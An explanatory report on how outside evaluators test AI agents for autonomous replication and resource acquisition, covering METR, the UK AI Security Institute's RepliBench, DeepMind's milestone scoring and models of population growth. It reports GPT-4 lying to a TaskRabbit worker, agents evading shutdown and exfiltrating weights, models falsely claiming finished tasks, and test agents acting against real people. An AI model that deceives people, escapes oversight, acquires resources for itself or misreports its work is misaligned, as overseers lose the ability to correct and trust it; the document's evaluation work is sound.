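# Third-party evaluations of AI agents that could replicate or acquire resources, and what their reports can establish about risk

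## What replication and resource acquisition mean, and who tests for them

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on other machines without human help. Resource acquisition means that an agent obtains money, accounts or computing power for its own use. An agent able to do both might keep running after the people responsible for it tried to stop it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists autonomous replication, along with deception and self-preservation, among the warning signs that more capable models might evade human oversight. A small number of organisations have tested leading AI models for these abilities since early 2023. Some of the testers work for the companies that build the models, one is part of a government, and others are nonprofits or university groups, and their reports often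 use the same words for different things.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an AI agent when engineers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of planning and acting. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe this loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model may write out some reasoning before naming an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the action on a computer, adds the outcome to the model's next input, and repeats the cycle. One of their runs included more than a hundred actions.

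The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with this file and enough compute (processors, whether owned, rented or stolen) can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, so the difficulty of replication is mostly in getting access to the file and paying for machines that can run it.

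Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the weights stay on servers the developer controls and customers only exchange text with the model. The developer can cancel an account, swap in a corrected version or shut down the processors, but none of these measures affects a copy on someone else's machines. To stop that copy, somebody has to discover that it exists, locate the machine and persuade or compel its owner to act, then repeat this for every other copy. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, already pose part of this problem. A hosting site can take the file down, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but nobody can recall the copies that people have saved, and no developer can make those people install a fix. Those copies have human owners who decide whether to run them, whereas a copy that an agent set up on machines it rented for itself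 might not.

A copy would be easier to stop if the agent had moved only its scaffold to a new machine and still sent its text to the developer's servers, because the developer could close the account it was using. So when researchers report that a model "copied itself", it matters whether it copied its weights too.

### Replication, persistence and the older term ARA

*RepliBench*, a suite of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks autonomous replication into four abilities. The agent has to obtain its own weights, deploy itself on new machines, get the money or compute to run there, and persist, meaning keep running despite faults and attempts to remove it. The Institute's definition of persistence includes staying outside human control for extended periods.

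Older documents often use a wider term, autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It comes from METR, an American nonprofit that went by the name ARC Evals when it proposed the idea in 2023. For Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote METR's study, an agent is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
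- use money or other resources to get more compute
- install its weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another

The Institute's list differs from METR's, so a model could meet one definition but not the other. The Institute counts getting the weights out of a guarded environment as a necessary ability. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out because somebody might leak or steal the weights, in which case the agent would not need to know how to escape. METR's list has no separate item for persistence, and the Institute's has none for adaptation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put more stress on exploiting software flaws and deceiving people in its version of ARA, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

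METR argued that these skills matter because they make it hard to set any upper limit on the harm an AI agent could do. A developer can roughly estimate what one supervised system could do. Once an agent can multiply outside human control, the estimate has to cover years of running time and perhaps millions of copies, and at that scale even crude schemes such as blackmail could do serious damage. This argument does not establish how likely such growth is.

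### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A test showing that an agent could replicate does not establish whether it would, or whether anyone would catch it. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires three things together: enough capability, a harmful propensity, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity.

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. Opportunity depends on the agent's surroundings, especially whether the safeguards there would let an attempt succeed. A model with rights over a company's cloud account may be able to create new machines, but the same model deployed as a customer-service chatbot cannot.

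In one run from METR's 2023 study, testers instructed an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model to obtain a student's university password through a deceptive email. The student had consented. The model refused ten times, in about 6 percent of its actions. Human overseers rewrote the refusals as statements of willingness and let the run continue, because they were studying the agent's ability, not its inclination. The agent then researched a different person with the same name and based its email on that person's life.

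That is decent evidence about the capability of one agent in 2023. It doesn't show the model's propensity, since the testers had manually removed its reluctance. Nor did it test opportunity, since the overseers stood ready to intercept any email before a spam filter or university security team had to stop it. A lack of attempts in ordinary use also doesn't show that a model is unable to copy itself.

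Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the most attention. The AI Security Institute cited experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out, and suggested that models may fail to replicate in the wild more because they lack the capability than because they lack the motivation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the evaluator Apollo Research, consider the roles of capability and motivation too poorly understood to build on. They would start with the system's surroundings, by limiting what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An organisation can already review the permissions it grants without settling any question about the model's inner tendencies. This approach does much less for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights sets the permissions.

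### The testers and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside the Alignment Research Center, the "ARC" in its old name. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced its spin-off in September 2023 and took its current name that December. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. The donors it names include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

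METR has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, listed that access among the conflicting incentives that could affect METR. At that time METR was also open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading companies. METR still depends on access to models, and this is probably a more important conflict than the donations were, because a tester can replace a donor more easily than it can replace the only company able to give it access to an unreleased model.

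The AI Security Institute is publicly funded and reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the body's original name, justified the expense by arguing that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that only governments could run tests that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The Institute has no power to demand models. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, according to the Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

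Three of the four major developers initially failed to give the UK AI Safety Institute their latest models before release, despite having voluntarily agreed to, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lists pre-deployment access among its assets, and by May 2026 it had tested Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In October 2026 it published an inquiry into the conduct of Mythos 5, a closed model, and a study of safeguards for open-weight protein models.

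Apollo Research, based in London, started out on philanthropic grants. It focuses on propensity, especially whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and much of its best-known work concerns closed models that developers let it examine before release. Palisade Research is an American nonprofit funded by donations and grants. It does not need a developer's invitation, because it can buy the same access to closed models as any customer or download open ones, but it usually sees a closed model only after its public release.

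University groups, funded by research grants and their own institutions, tend to study copying in open-weight models, because an experiment in which a model copies its own weights requires the weights file, and companies with closed models do not give outsiders that file. One of the best-known studies of this type is a 2025 paper by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai on self-replication with no human intervention.

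Developers pay for their own tests and have the most access to their models, including unfinished versions. Bengio and colleagues found that most leading developers now test new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control. Developers also have an interest in the results of their own tests, which is one reason outside bodies sometimes review a developer's evidence without running a full set of tests themselves. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

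### METR's evaluation reports since 2023

METR keeps a public list of its reports on individual models and marks each one as a partnership with the developer or as having no company involvement. METR accepts no payment for these reports. The list includes fifteen reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them partnerships.

| Year | In partnership with the developer | No company involvement |
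|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude (March) | None |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (August); o1-preview (September); Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original version (October) | None |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (January); GPT-4.5 (February); Claude 3.7 (April); o3 and o4-mini (April); GPT-5 (August); GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | DeepSeek-V3 (February); DeepSeek-R1 (March); DeepSeek and Qwen (June) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (June); Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | None |

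Every partnership report concerns a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three reports without company involvement concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Both companies publish their models' weights, so METR could test the models without permission. The list includes no models from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR has worked with Google and Meta on other assessments and xAI has given METR access. A model's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean that METR found it safe, or even tested it.

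"Partnership" also means less than a reader might assume. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR asked people not to treat the 2023 work, which it called informal pilots, as an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. METR said it had never meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

The list includes two reports from 2026, compared with nine from 2025. In 2026 METR also did a different kind of study, of how companies use agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether agents inside those companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal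 one.

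## What an agent would need in order to spread and survive

Before evaluators test an AI agent for replication, they have to decide which abilities matter. They usually start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how some harm could happen, with estimates for steps nobody has tested. A threat model is weaker evidence than an experiment because a wrong estimate can go unnoticed for years. But it can cover events that no responsible tester would cause, such as thousands of agents funding themselves through fraud.

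METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In a later third-party report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. Agents might start doing this on their own, or a person might release them on purpose. Palisade Research treats these as separate threats in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) and expects an agent acting on its own to face additional barriers. A person releasing an agent can supply the weights, the first machine and some starting money.

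### METR's route, step by step

For an agent to spread, its weights must first leave the developer's control. The model might copy them out itself, or people might leak, steal or publish them. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that people holding leaked weights could train the model further, so the agent that spreads might be more capable than the one evaluators tested. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), agents had broken into computer systems and out of containment by October 2026, but full escape was still hypothetical.

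Agents could also multiply without holding their own weights. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a theoretical paper from Harvard University and NTT Research, describes agents that use stolen accounts to run other agents and agents that recruit AI systems already running elsewhere. Both kinds would be easier to stop than agents that hold their own weights.

The agents then need an income. METR's example was email fraud against businesses, where agents with 5 percent of the criminal market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR assumed the 5 percent share and did not derive it from a test. Agents would have to take that share from the people who already commit this fraud, while banks and email providers tried to stop both.

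*Self-Sovereign Agent*, an academic paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), offers some evidence about lawful earnings. To break even, it argues, an agent's expected revenue must at least cover the cost of running the model, its tools and servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The paper cites one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different system with reported running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would make only a small profit, but the figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent made one. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

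Agents with money could rent or buy processors. Because they are not legal entities, they could have trouble with sellers who check customers' identity. METR thought that front companies would probably get agents past basic checks, and that agents might otherwise buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. It estimated that these cards made up about 10 percent of the compute then available for running models. Buying them would help only if a sufficiently capable model could run on them.

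Programmers can already automate the purchase of servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy their own servers and multiply, controlled only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The researchers ran them against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market. Such a test can show that the purchasing code works, but not whether real customers would keep paying or server companies would close the accounts.

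To avoid shutdown, agents might spread across many hidden clusters of machines, so that seizing one would leave the rest running. After speaking to experts, METR concluded that agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they used existing anonymity methods competently. The agents would have to avoid serious mistakes for months while investigators looked for them. An organisation that deploys agents can limit their spending and the number of copies in advance, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Once a population has spread, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

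METR saw no decisive barrier to a population of agents doing the work of thousands or even millions of people. Model size helps to explain why that range is so wide. As an illustration, if agents earn $200 million a year and rent servers with eight data-centre processors each, at $2 per processor per hour, a server costs about $140,000 a year and they can afford about 1,400. If the model needs 20 servers, they can run about 70 installations. If each installation produces 15,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and each agent uses 50, the population is about 21,000 agents. With the same income, a model small enough to reach that speed on one server would allow about 420,000.

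### Why replication was not METR's first priority

METR found no decisive barrier, meaning that it could not name an obstacle certain to stop competent agents. It still gave replication a lower priority than general autonomy as a threshold for its evaluations. These positions are compatible because several lesser obstacles might stop most agents, and a population that survived might do little harm.

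General autonomy, the ability to carry out long and varied tasks without help, also matters for dangers other than replication. An agent that has it might automate AI research or sabotage the company using it, without copying itself. An evaluator who tests for general autonomy doesn't have to predict which danger will come first. A narrow replication test could miss an agent that is dangerous in some other way, or fail a capable agent over one awkward step, such as opening an account.

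In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still treated rogue replication as one of two key threat models. The other was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold.

### When a population grows

Qu and colleagues add that a population of agents that covers its costs must also start new copies faster than others take copies down if it is to last. An agent with plenty of money but only one host would fail this condition, because shutting down that host would stop it.

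The numbers in this example are invented. Each copy of an agent earns $300 a week and costs $200 a week to run, which leaves $100. Setting up a new copy costs $1,000, and faults and defenders together remove 5 percent of copies each week. If 100 copies pool their savings, they can buy 10 new copies a week with the $10,000, while losing 5. The population grows by 5 percent a week and doubles in about 14 weeks. If income falls to $240 per copy and everything else stays the same, the 100 copies can afford only 4 new ones a week while still losing 5, so the population shrinks.

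| Illustrative case, 100 copies | Weekly income per copy | Weekly running cost per copy | New copies | Copies lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300 | $200 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Lower income | $240 | $200 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Dearer compute | $300 | $260 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Faster removal | $300 | $200 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

As a formula, the weekly growth rate is:

(income − running cost) ÷ set-up cost − loss rate

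Once starting costs and losses are included, each copy has to earn more than $250 a week for the population to grow. If each earned $220, it would cover its own running costs, but the population would still shrink. Testing only whether an agent can cover its running costs would therefore set too low a threshold for population growth.

The example treats every copy as equally productive however many there are. Crawley and Tanaka examined what happens if agents become better at acquiring resources by working together. They begin with agents that work alone. In each round, an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* agents on average, and the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members. If *N* is the number of agents and *τ* the length of a round, the population changes according to:

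*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*)

It grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. The starting number doesn't matter, because additions and losses rise in proportion to it.

For agents that collaborate, Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with *p*(*N*), the chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds. They model the attempt as a search through branching possibilities, in which each doubling of the work removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Larger groups do more useful work, so they succeed more often, with diminishing returns.

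This can create a critical population size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful joint attempt increases the number of agents by half and that each round removes a tenth of them. The population grows only if the joint attempt succeeds more than 20 percent of the time. If 20 agents succeed 10 percent of the time and 200 agents succeed 30 percent of the time, the group of 20 shrinks and the group of 200 grows, even though every agent runs the same model. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and have studied it in animal populations.

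Crawley and Tanaka present their work as a toy theory, not a forecast. They assume that machines and accounts don't run short and that defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one. In practice, a large population might well attract more attention, which would slow or reverse its growth. But they do identify a gap in ordinary testing, since an evaluator who watches a handful of agents fail can't assume that several thousand would fail too. They propose testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and repeating the measurements for each new generation of models.

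### How much danger replication would add

Researchers disagree about how much autonomous replication matters. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that the field discussed the threat too little and that the world was approaching a point of no return and needed a nonproliferation treaty. If a processor rents for a dollar an hour and an agent running on it can reliably earn more than that, the agent can keep renting more processors. Defenders who miss a single copy may have to start again. Many critics accept that such agents could be hard to eradicate but doubt that they would become powerful.

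Hardware is one reason to doubt that agents could spread and survive. The strongest models need many expensive processors working together, and a buyer of 160 data-centre processors is easier to notice than a buyer of one gaming card. Agents could split a large model across ordinary data-centre connections, though slow links might leave much of the hardware idle. They could also use a smaller model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices, with populations that might double in days. Agents using small models would be harder to find and shut down, but they would probably also be worse at earning money and evading investigators than agents using the strongest models. The need for hardware is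 therefore a better reason to doubt that a population of agents would be powerful than to doubt that it would persist.

Identity checks might also stop agents from getting compute. Some critics think agents' crimes would be hard to prevent but their payments for processors would be fairly easy to block. Others reply that sellers in many countries ask few questions and that agents could recruit people to buy for them. Both sides could be partly right, because checks can work without stopping every purchase. In the starting case above, anything that raised the cost of setting up a copy from $1,000 to more than $2,000 would turn growth into decline.

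AI companies have far more processors than rogue agents would, and defenders could use newer models than the ones that escaped. Rogue agents would have to keep improving while hiding, and a population rich enough to matter would leave more evidence for the police. The usual reply is that agents can survive without keeping up. If governments paused AI development because of some danger, rogue agents might also continue to improve and make the pause harder to sustain. Critics answer that a world able to agree on a pause could also cut off most of the agents' compute. This dispute is largely about how governments would behave, which tests of a model cannot establish.

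The objection that I would expect to worry an evaluator most is about cheaper routes to the same harm.

Criminals can already direct obedient agents to commit fraud. A misaligned agent inside a company may have access to processors, code and important decisions, and would gain little by leaving. In its 2025 report, METR acknowledged that agents might contribute to an AI takeover by sabotaging AI developers or other institutions, without replicating.

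Palisade's researchers note that people would still have no single off switch for an agent that had replicated. Evaluators can also use replication to bound one kind of risk, because an agent that can't keep itself running while people try to remove it is unlikely to be much of a threat as an independent actor. That bound doesn't cover sabotage by an agent that a company itself keeps running.

Together, the arguments make a stronger case that a small population of agents could survive than that a large one could rival governments or leading AI companies. The claim about rivaling them depends on the population continuing to grow after defenders have noticed it, which METR's estimates do not establish.

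### From a threat model to a test

A threat model helps evaluators choose what to measure. The growth condition suggests measuring an agent's income after costs, the expense of setting up a working copy, and the rate at which copies fail or defenders remove them. Crawley and Tanaka's work suggests also measuring how these change with the number of agents. Testing whether an agent can copy a file to an unguarded machine covers only a small part of this.

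It also gives evaluators something to compare their results with. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured performance on software tasks, projected six months of further progress, and asked whether agents at that level could acquire, maintain and defend the resources for rogue replication. It judged this very unlikely, partly because agents would need to be much more reliable when police and fraud teams were working against them. The judgement covered OpenAI models developed over the following six months, until spring 2026, provided that progress stayed on trend.

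METR's threat model can't be used to calculate the probability of rogue replication. Nobody has measured how much agents could earn from fraud at scale or how quickly defenders would find them, and a small change in either can make a growing population of agents shrink. Multiplying separate guesses for the probability of each step would also be misleading, because an agent skilled enough to earn money undetected is more likely to be able to hide its machines too. And once defenders had discovered one population, they would probably change their methods, so earlier estimates might not apply to the next.

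## Tests of the separate skills

Most evaluators test for replication by splitting it into skills, setting an agent several tasks for each skill, and scoring each task separately. This lets them study a dangerous process without letting it happen, and see where an agent gets stuck. If they tested only the whole process, a model that failed at the last step would get the same result as one that failed at the first. However, it is hard to judge from the separate scores whether an agent could complete all the steps in order.

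### ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals, the outside group that became METR, used this approach in early 2023 to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with the developers' permission. According to Gizmochina, the tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, phishing a particular person, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself, according to the safety document that OpenAI published with the model.

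One episode got far more attention than that finding. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human" to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that people did much of the work.

Researchers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its browsing commands and described each page in text. The model wrote the job advert, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account.

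When the model tried to log in to the new account, it got another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate the puzzle to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and entered the worker's answer, but the website showed a second puzzle. Before the model sent it, the worker asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. It then sent the second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA expired before it could submit the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the run.

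| Part of the episode | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person | Researchers, in the prompt |
| Accounts, false name and money | Researchers |
| Operating the browser | A researcher, on the model's commands |
| Writing the advert and choosing the worker | The model |
| Going back to the worker for help with the login | A researcher, through a hint |
| Claiming a vision impairment | The model |
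| Logging in to the new account | Nobody, because the CAPTCHA expired |

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, although the researchers had already given it a false identity to use. The episode is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person in a short text conversation, but poor evidence that it could get through a website's defences alone. ARC Evals had deliberately allowed this kind of help to explore abilities slightly beyond the reach of the models it was testing, but the help makes it hard to tell how far beyond their reach those abilities were.

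### METR's twelve tasks

The group had stopped giving such help by the time it ran the larger study it published in December 2023. In that study, people could override a model's refusals, as they did in the phishing run against a student, but could not rescue a stuck agent.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a server and phishing a chosen target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the others.

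Those results suggest that the four agents were a long way from autonomous replication. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their tests could not rule it out for agents in the near future. They thought the tests offered little assurance about a next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods), unless evaluators also tested those models partway through training. Further training might also make the existing models much better agents, even if it was not aimed at replication.

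Part of the problem is scoring. If evaluators record only passes and failures, an agent that makes one mistake near the end of a long task gets the same zero as one that never got started. A modest improvement in the model could then turn several near misses into passes at once, with little warning in the earlier scores.

### Credit for partial progress

Google DeepMind tried to measure how close agents came to completing the tasks they failed. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) describe the developer's own test of its Gemini models on what they call self-proliferation. They divided each task into milestones and recorded which ones an agent reached. Where an agent failed, they had it propose several actions at a time, and a human expert picked the best. They could then express the expert's help in bits of information.

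Choosing one option out of eight takes three bits of information. Suppose a task has five difficult points, and at each one the model proposes the right action one time in eight. The expert supplies 15 bits in total, and the model's chance of getting through all five points alone is about 1 in 33,000. If the model improves until it is right half the time at each point, it needs only five bits of help, and its chance of getting through alone rises to 1 in 32. The weaker model would probably score zero on a pass-or-fail test however often evaluators repeated the task, but the number of bits would still show how much help it needed.

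This improves considerably on the CAPTCHA episode, where nobody could say how much the researcher's hint had helped. It still depends on the expert's judgement of the best action, and on the model proposing a useful one. Milestones can also mislead, because the early ones may be the easy ones, and an agent that reaches four out of five may still lack the hardest skill completely.

Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini models of the time but did report early warning signs.

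### RepliBench

In April 2025, the AI Security Institute, a third party, published RepliBench, a much larger set of tests. The Institute designed it by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study accidents. They start from the accident and work backwards through everything that would have to happen for it to occur. The Institute started from successful replication, worked back to its four component abilities, and divided those until it reached skills it could test. This produced 20 families of tasks containing 86 individual tasks, many with easier and harder variants.

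All the tests ran inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The AI Security Institute simulated outside services, such as cloud providers and payment companies, where it could.

| Ability | Example of a task | How the models did in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength | Succeeded against simple security, struggled with more realistic defences |
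| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks; pass an identity check with a fabricated document | Good at using providers' websites and cryptocurrency; failed the identity check completely |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy that can then make a copy of itself | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

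The AI Security Institute tested five leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants were counted. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at that time but were improving rapidly.

Those percentages are easy to misread because the Institute used pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a pass@10 of about 52 percent. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a task such as writing a program, where a failure only wastes some time, but it is much too generous if a failed attempt would lock an account or set off an alarm.

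Some failures were also weak evidence that the models lacked the skill. Models reported finishing tasks when they had taken no action, ended runs early despite instructions, or skipped parts that seemed ethically questionable. A few identified the environment as simulated and then refused to continue.

RepliBench is more useful for showing that a model can't replicate than for showing that it can. If the fault tree is right, an agent needs all the abilities to replicate, so failing at any one of them should prevent it. The Institute meant the results to support safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) that rest on a model's inability to do something.

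That inference depends on the tree including every route to replication. An agent that fails the identity check might still find a careless seller or a human accomplice, and one whose weights have leaked doesn't need to steal them. The Institute warned that replication might soon become possible with human assistance. The complete failure at the identity check was also probably temporary. Many of the models tried to draw the identity card with simple graphics code, and the Institute expected scores to rise substantially because image generators had improved since it ran the test.

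### Results after April 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer scores for 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. These scores are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, a stricter measure than pass@10, so they aren't directly comparable with the April results.

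The AI Security Institute calculated its margins of error from the spread of scores between tasks, and with only 11 tasks these margins can be wide. If the success rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be about 11 points. A rise from under 5 percent to over 60 is far larger than this error could explain, but a gap of a few points between two models would be weak evidence of a real difference.

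In the third quarter of 2025 the highest scores in each domain were:

- 80 percent for obtaining weights
- 84 percent for obtaining compute
- 46 percent for replicating onto compute
- 70 percent for persisting there

The clearest weakness was in setting up the copy. The Institute didn't name the models, and the top scores may belong to different ones.

The third-party benchmark *SOCK* (September 2025) gave eight leading models command-line tasks in replication and persistence. The models succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task pairings, or 65 percent. This is higher than the Institute's 46 percent, but the two rates come from different tasks, so they don't conflict. *SOCK* grades its tasks by level, and no model got beyond level 2 for either ability. Overall scores ranged from about 8 to 53. The paper attributes this spread largely to how efficiently the models worked, and not to ability alone.

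The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which runs to late October 2026, lists no later RepliBench scores. In March 2026 the Institute introduced a related benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and that summer it reported that letting agents use more compute during a test changes their measured ability. Models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so current models would probably score well above 46 percent.

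### From separate scores to the whole process

Suppose that an agent passes the four stages of replication 90, 80, 60 and 50 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. If success at each stage is independent of the others, its chance of completing all four in one try is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 22 percent

If it makes five independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

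1 − (1 − 0.216)⁵ ≈ 0.70, or about 70 percent

So the same four scores can support both the claim that the agent usually fails and the claim that it will probably succeed. Both calculations assume independence, which is unlikely between stages or between tries.

The agent fails at the four stages in 10, 20, 40 and 50 percent of runs. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they affect only half of the runs, and the agent completes the process in the other half. If they overlap as little as possible, every run contains a failure, because the rates add up to 120 percent, and the agent never completes the process. The separate scores alone are therefore consistent with any overall success rate from 0 to 50 percent.

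Dependence between the stages could put the chance of completing the whole process above or below 22 percent. An agent that loses track of its goal is likely to do badly at every later stage, which concentrates failures in the same runs and raises the chance of completing the whole process. But evaluators usually start each test from a clean position, with a working account or a suitable server already in place. The later stages would be harder in a continuous run, because the agent would have to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions. It might have rented a machine too small for its weights, or opened an account in a way that gets it closed a week later.

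An agent might also be able to retry a stage without starting over. With two independent tries at each stage, its chance of completing the process in a single run rises from 22 percent to about 60 percent.

It is no safer to assume that whole tries are independent. An agent that fails because it lacks a skill will fail for the same reason every time, so five tries give it little more chance than one. Failed tries can also alert defenders. If each failure has an even chance of leading them to stop the agent for good, its chance of succeeding within five tries is about 35 percent, half the earlier figure. But thousands of agents in use at different companies would have far more than five tries between them, and defenders at one company might not hear about a failure at another.

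| Assumption, with stage scores of 90, 80, 60 and 50 percent | Chance of completing the process |
|---|---|
| One try, failures spread over different runs | 0% |
| One try, stages independent | 22% |
| One try, failures all in the same runs | 50% |
| One run, two independent tries at each stage | 60% |
| Five tries, same outcome every time | 22% |
| Five tries, half of the failures end the attempt for good | 35% |
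| Five tries, fully independent | 70% |

The last three rows treat the stages as independent within each try.

The Institute's top scores from 2025 also happen to multiply to about 22 percent, but that product isn't an estimate of any model's chance of replicating. If the scores belong to different models, no single model's scores would give a product that high. Each score is also an average over several tasks. An agent could score 46 percent at replicating onto compute by always passing nearly half of the tasks and always failing the rest. If one of the tasks it always fails is essential, it has no chance of completing the process. An experiment that runs the whole chain doesn't require multiplying scores, because it measures the dependence between stages directly.

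### What simulated services leave out

Evaluators have good reasons to simulate banks and cloud providers. Opening real accounts with forged documents would be a crime, and an agent with internet access may go beyond its task. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given them internet access because an attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

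A simulated service can test whether an agent understands a sign-up form, chooses a suitable server and sends a payment correctly. It usually can't test whether the agent would get past the checks that follow. A real bank may accept a customer and freeze the account days later, after its fraud team has compared the pattern of payments with others. A cloud provider may notice that forty new customers behave identically. Both employ people who can phone the customer or change the rules after an attack. An agent that opens one simulated account hasn't faced any of these checks, and the population growth described earlier would require it to succeed many times.

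For these reasons, simulated tests probably overstate what an agent could do against a well-defended company. But they may understate what it could do in the real world, where it could look for the least careful company. In RepliBench the agent must pass a fixed identity check, while a real agent could try another seller. Nobody has published a measurement of how many sellers of compute would accept an agent as a customer, and that number may matter more than the agent's score on the check.

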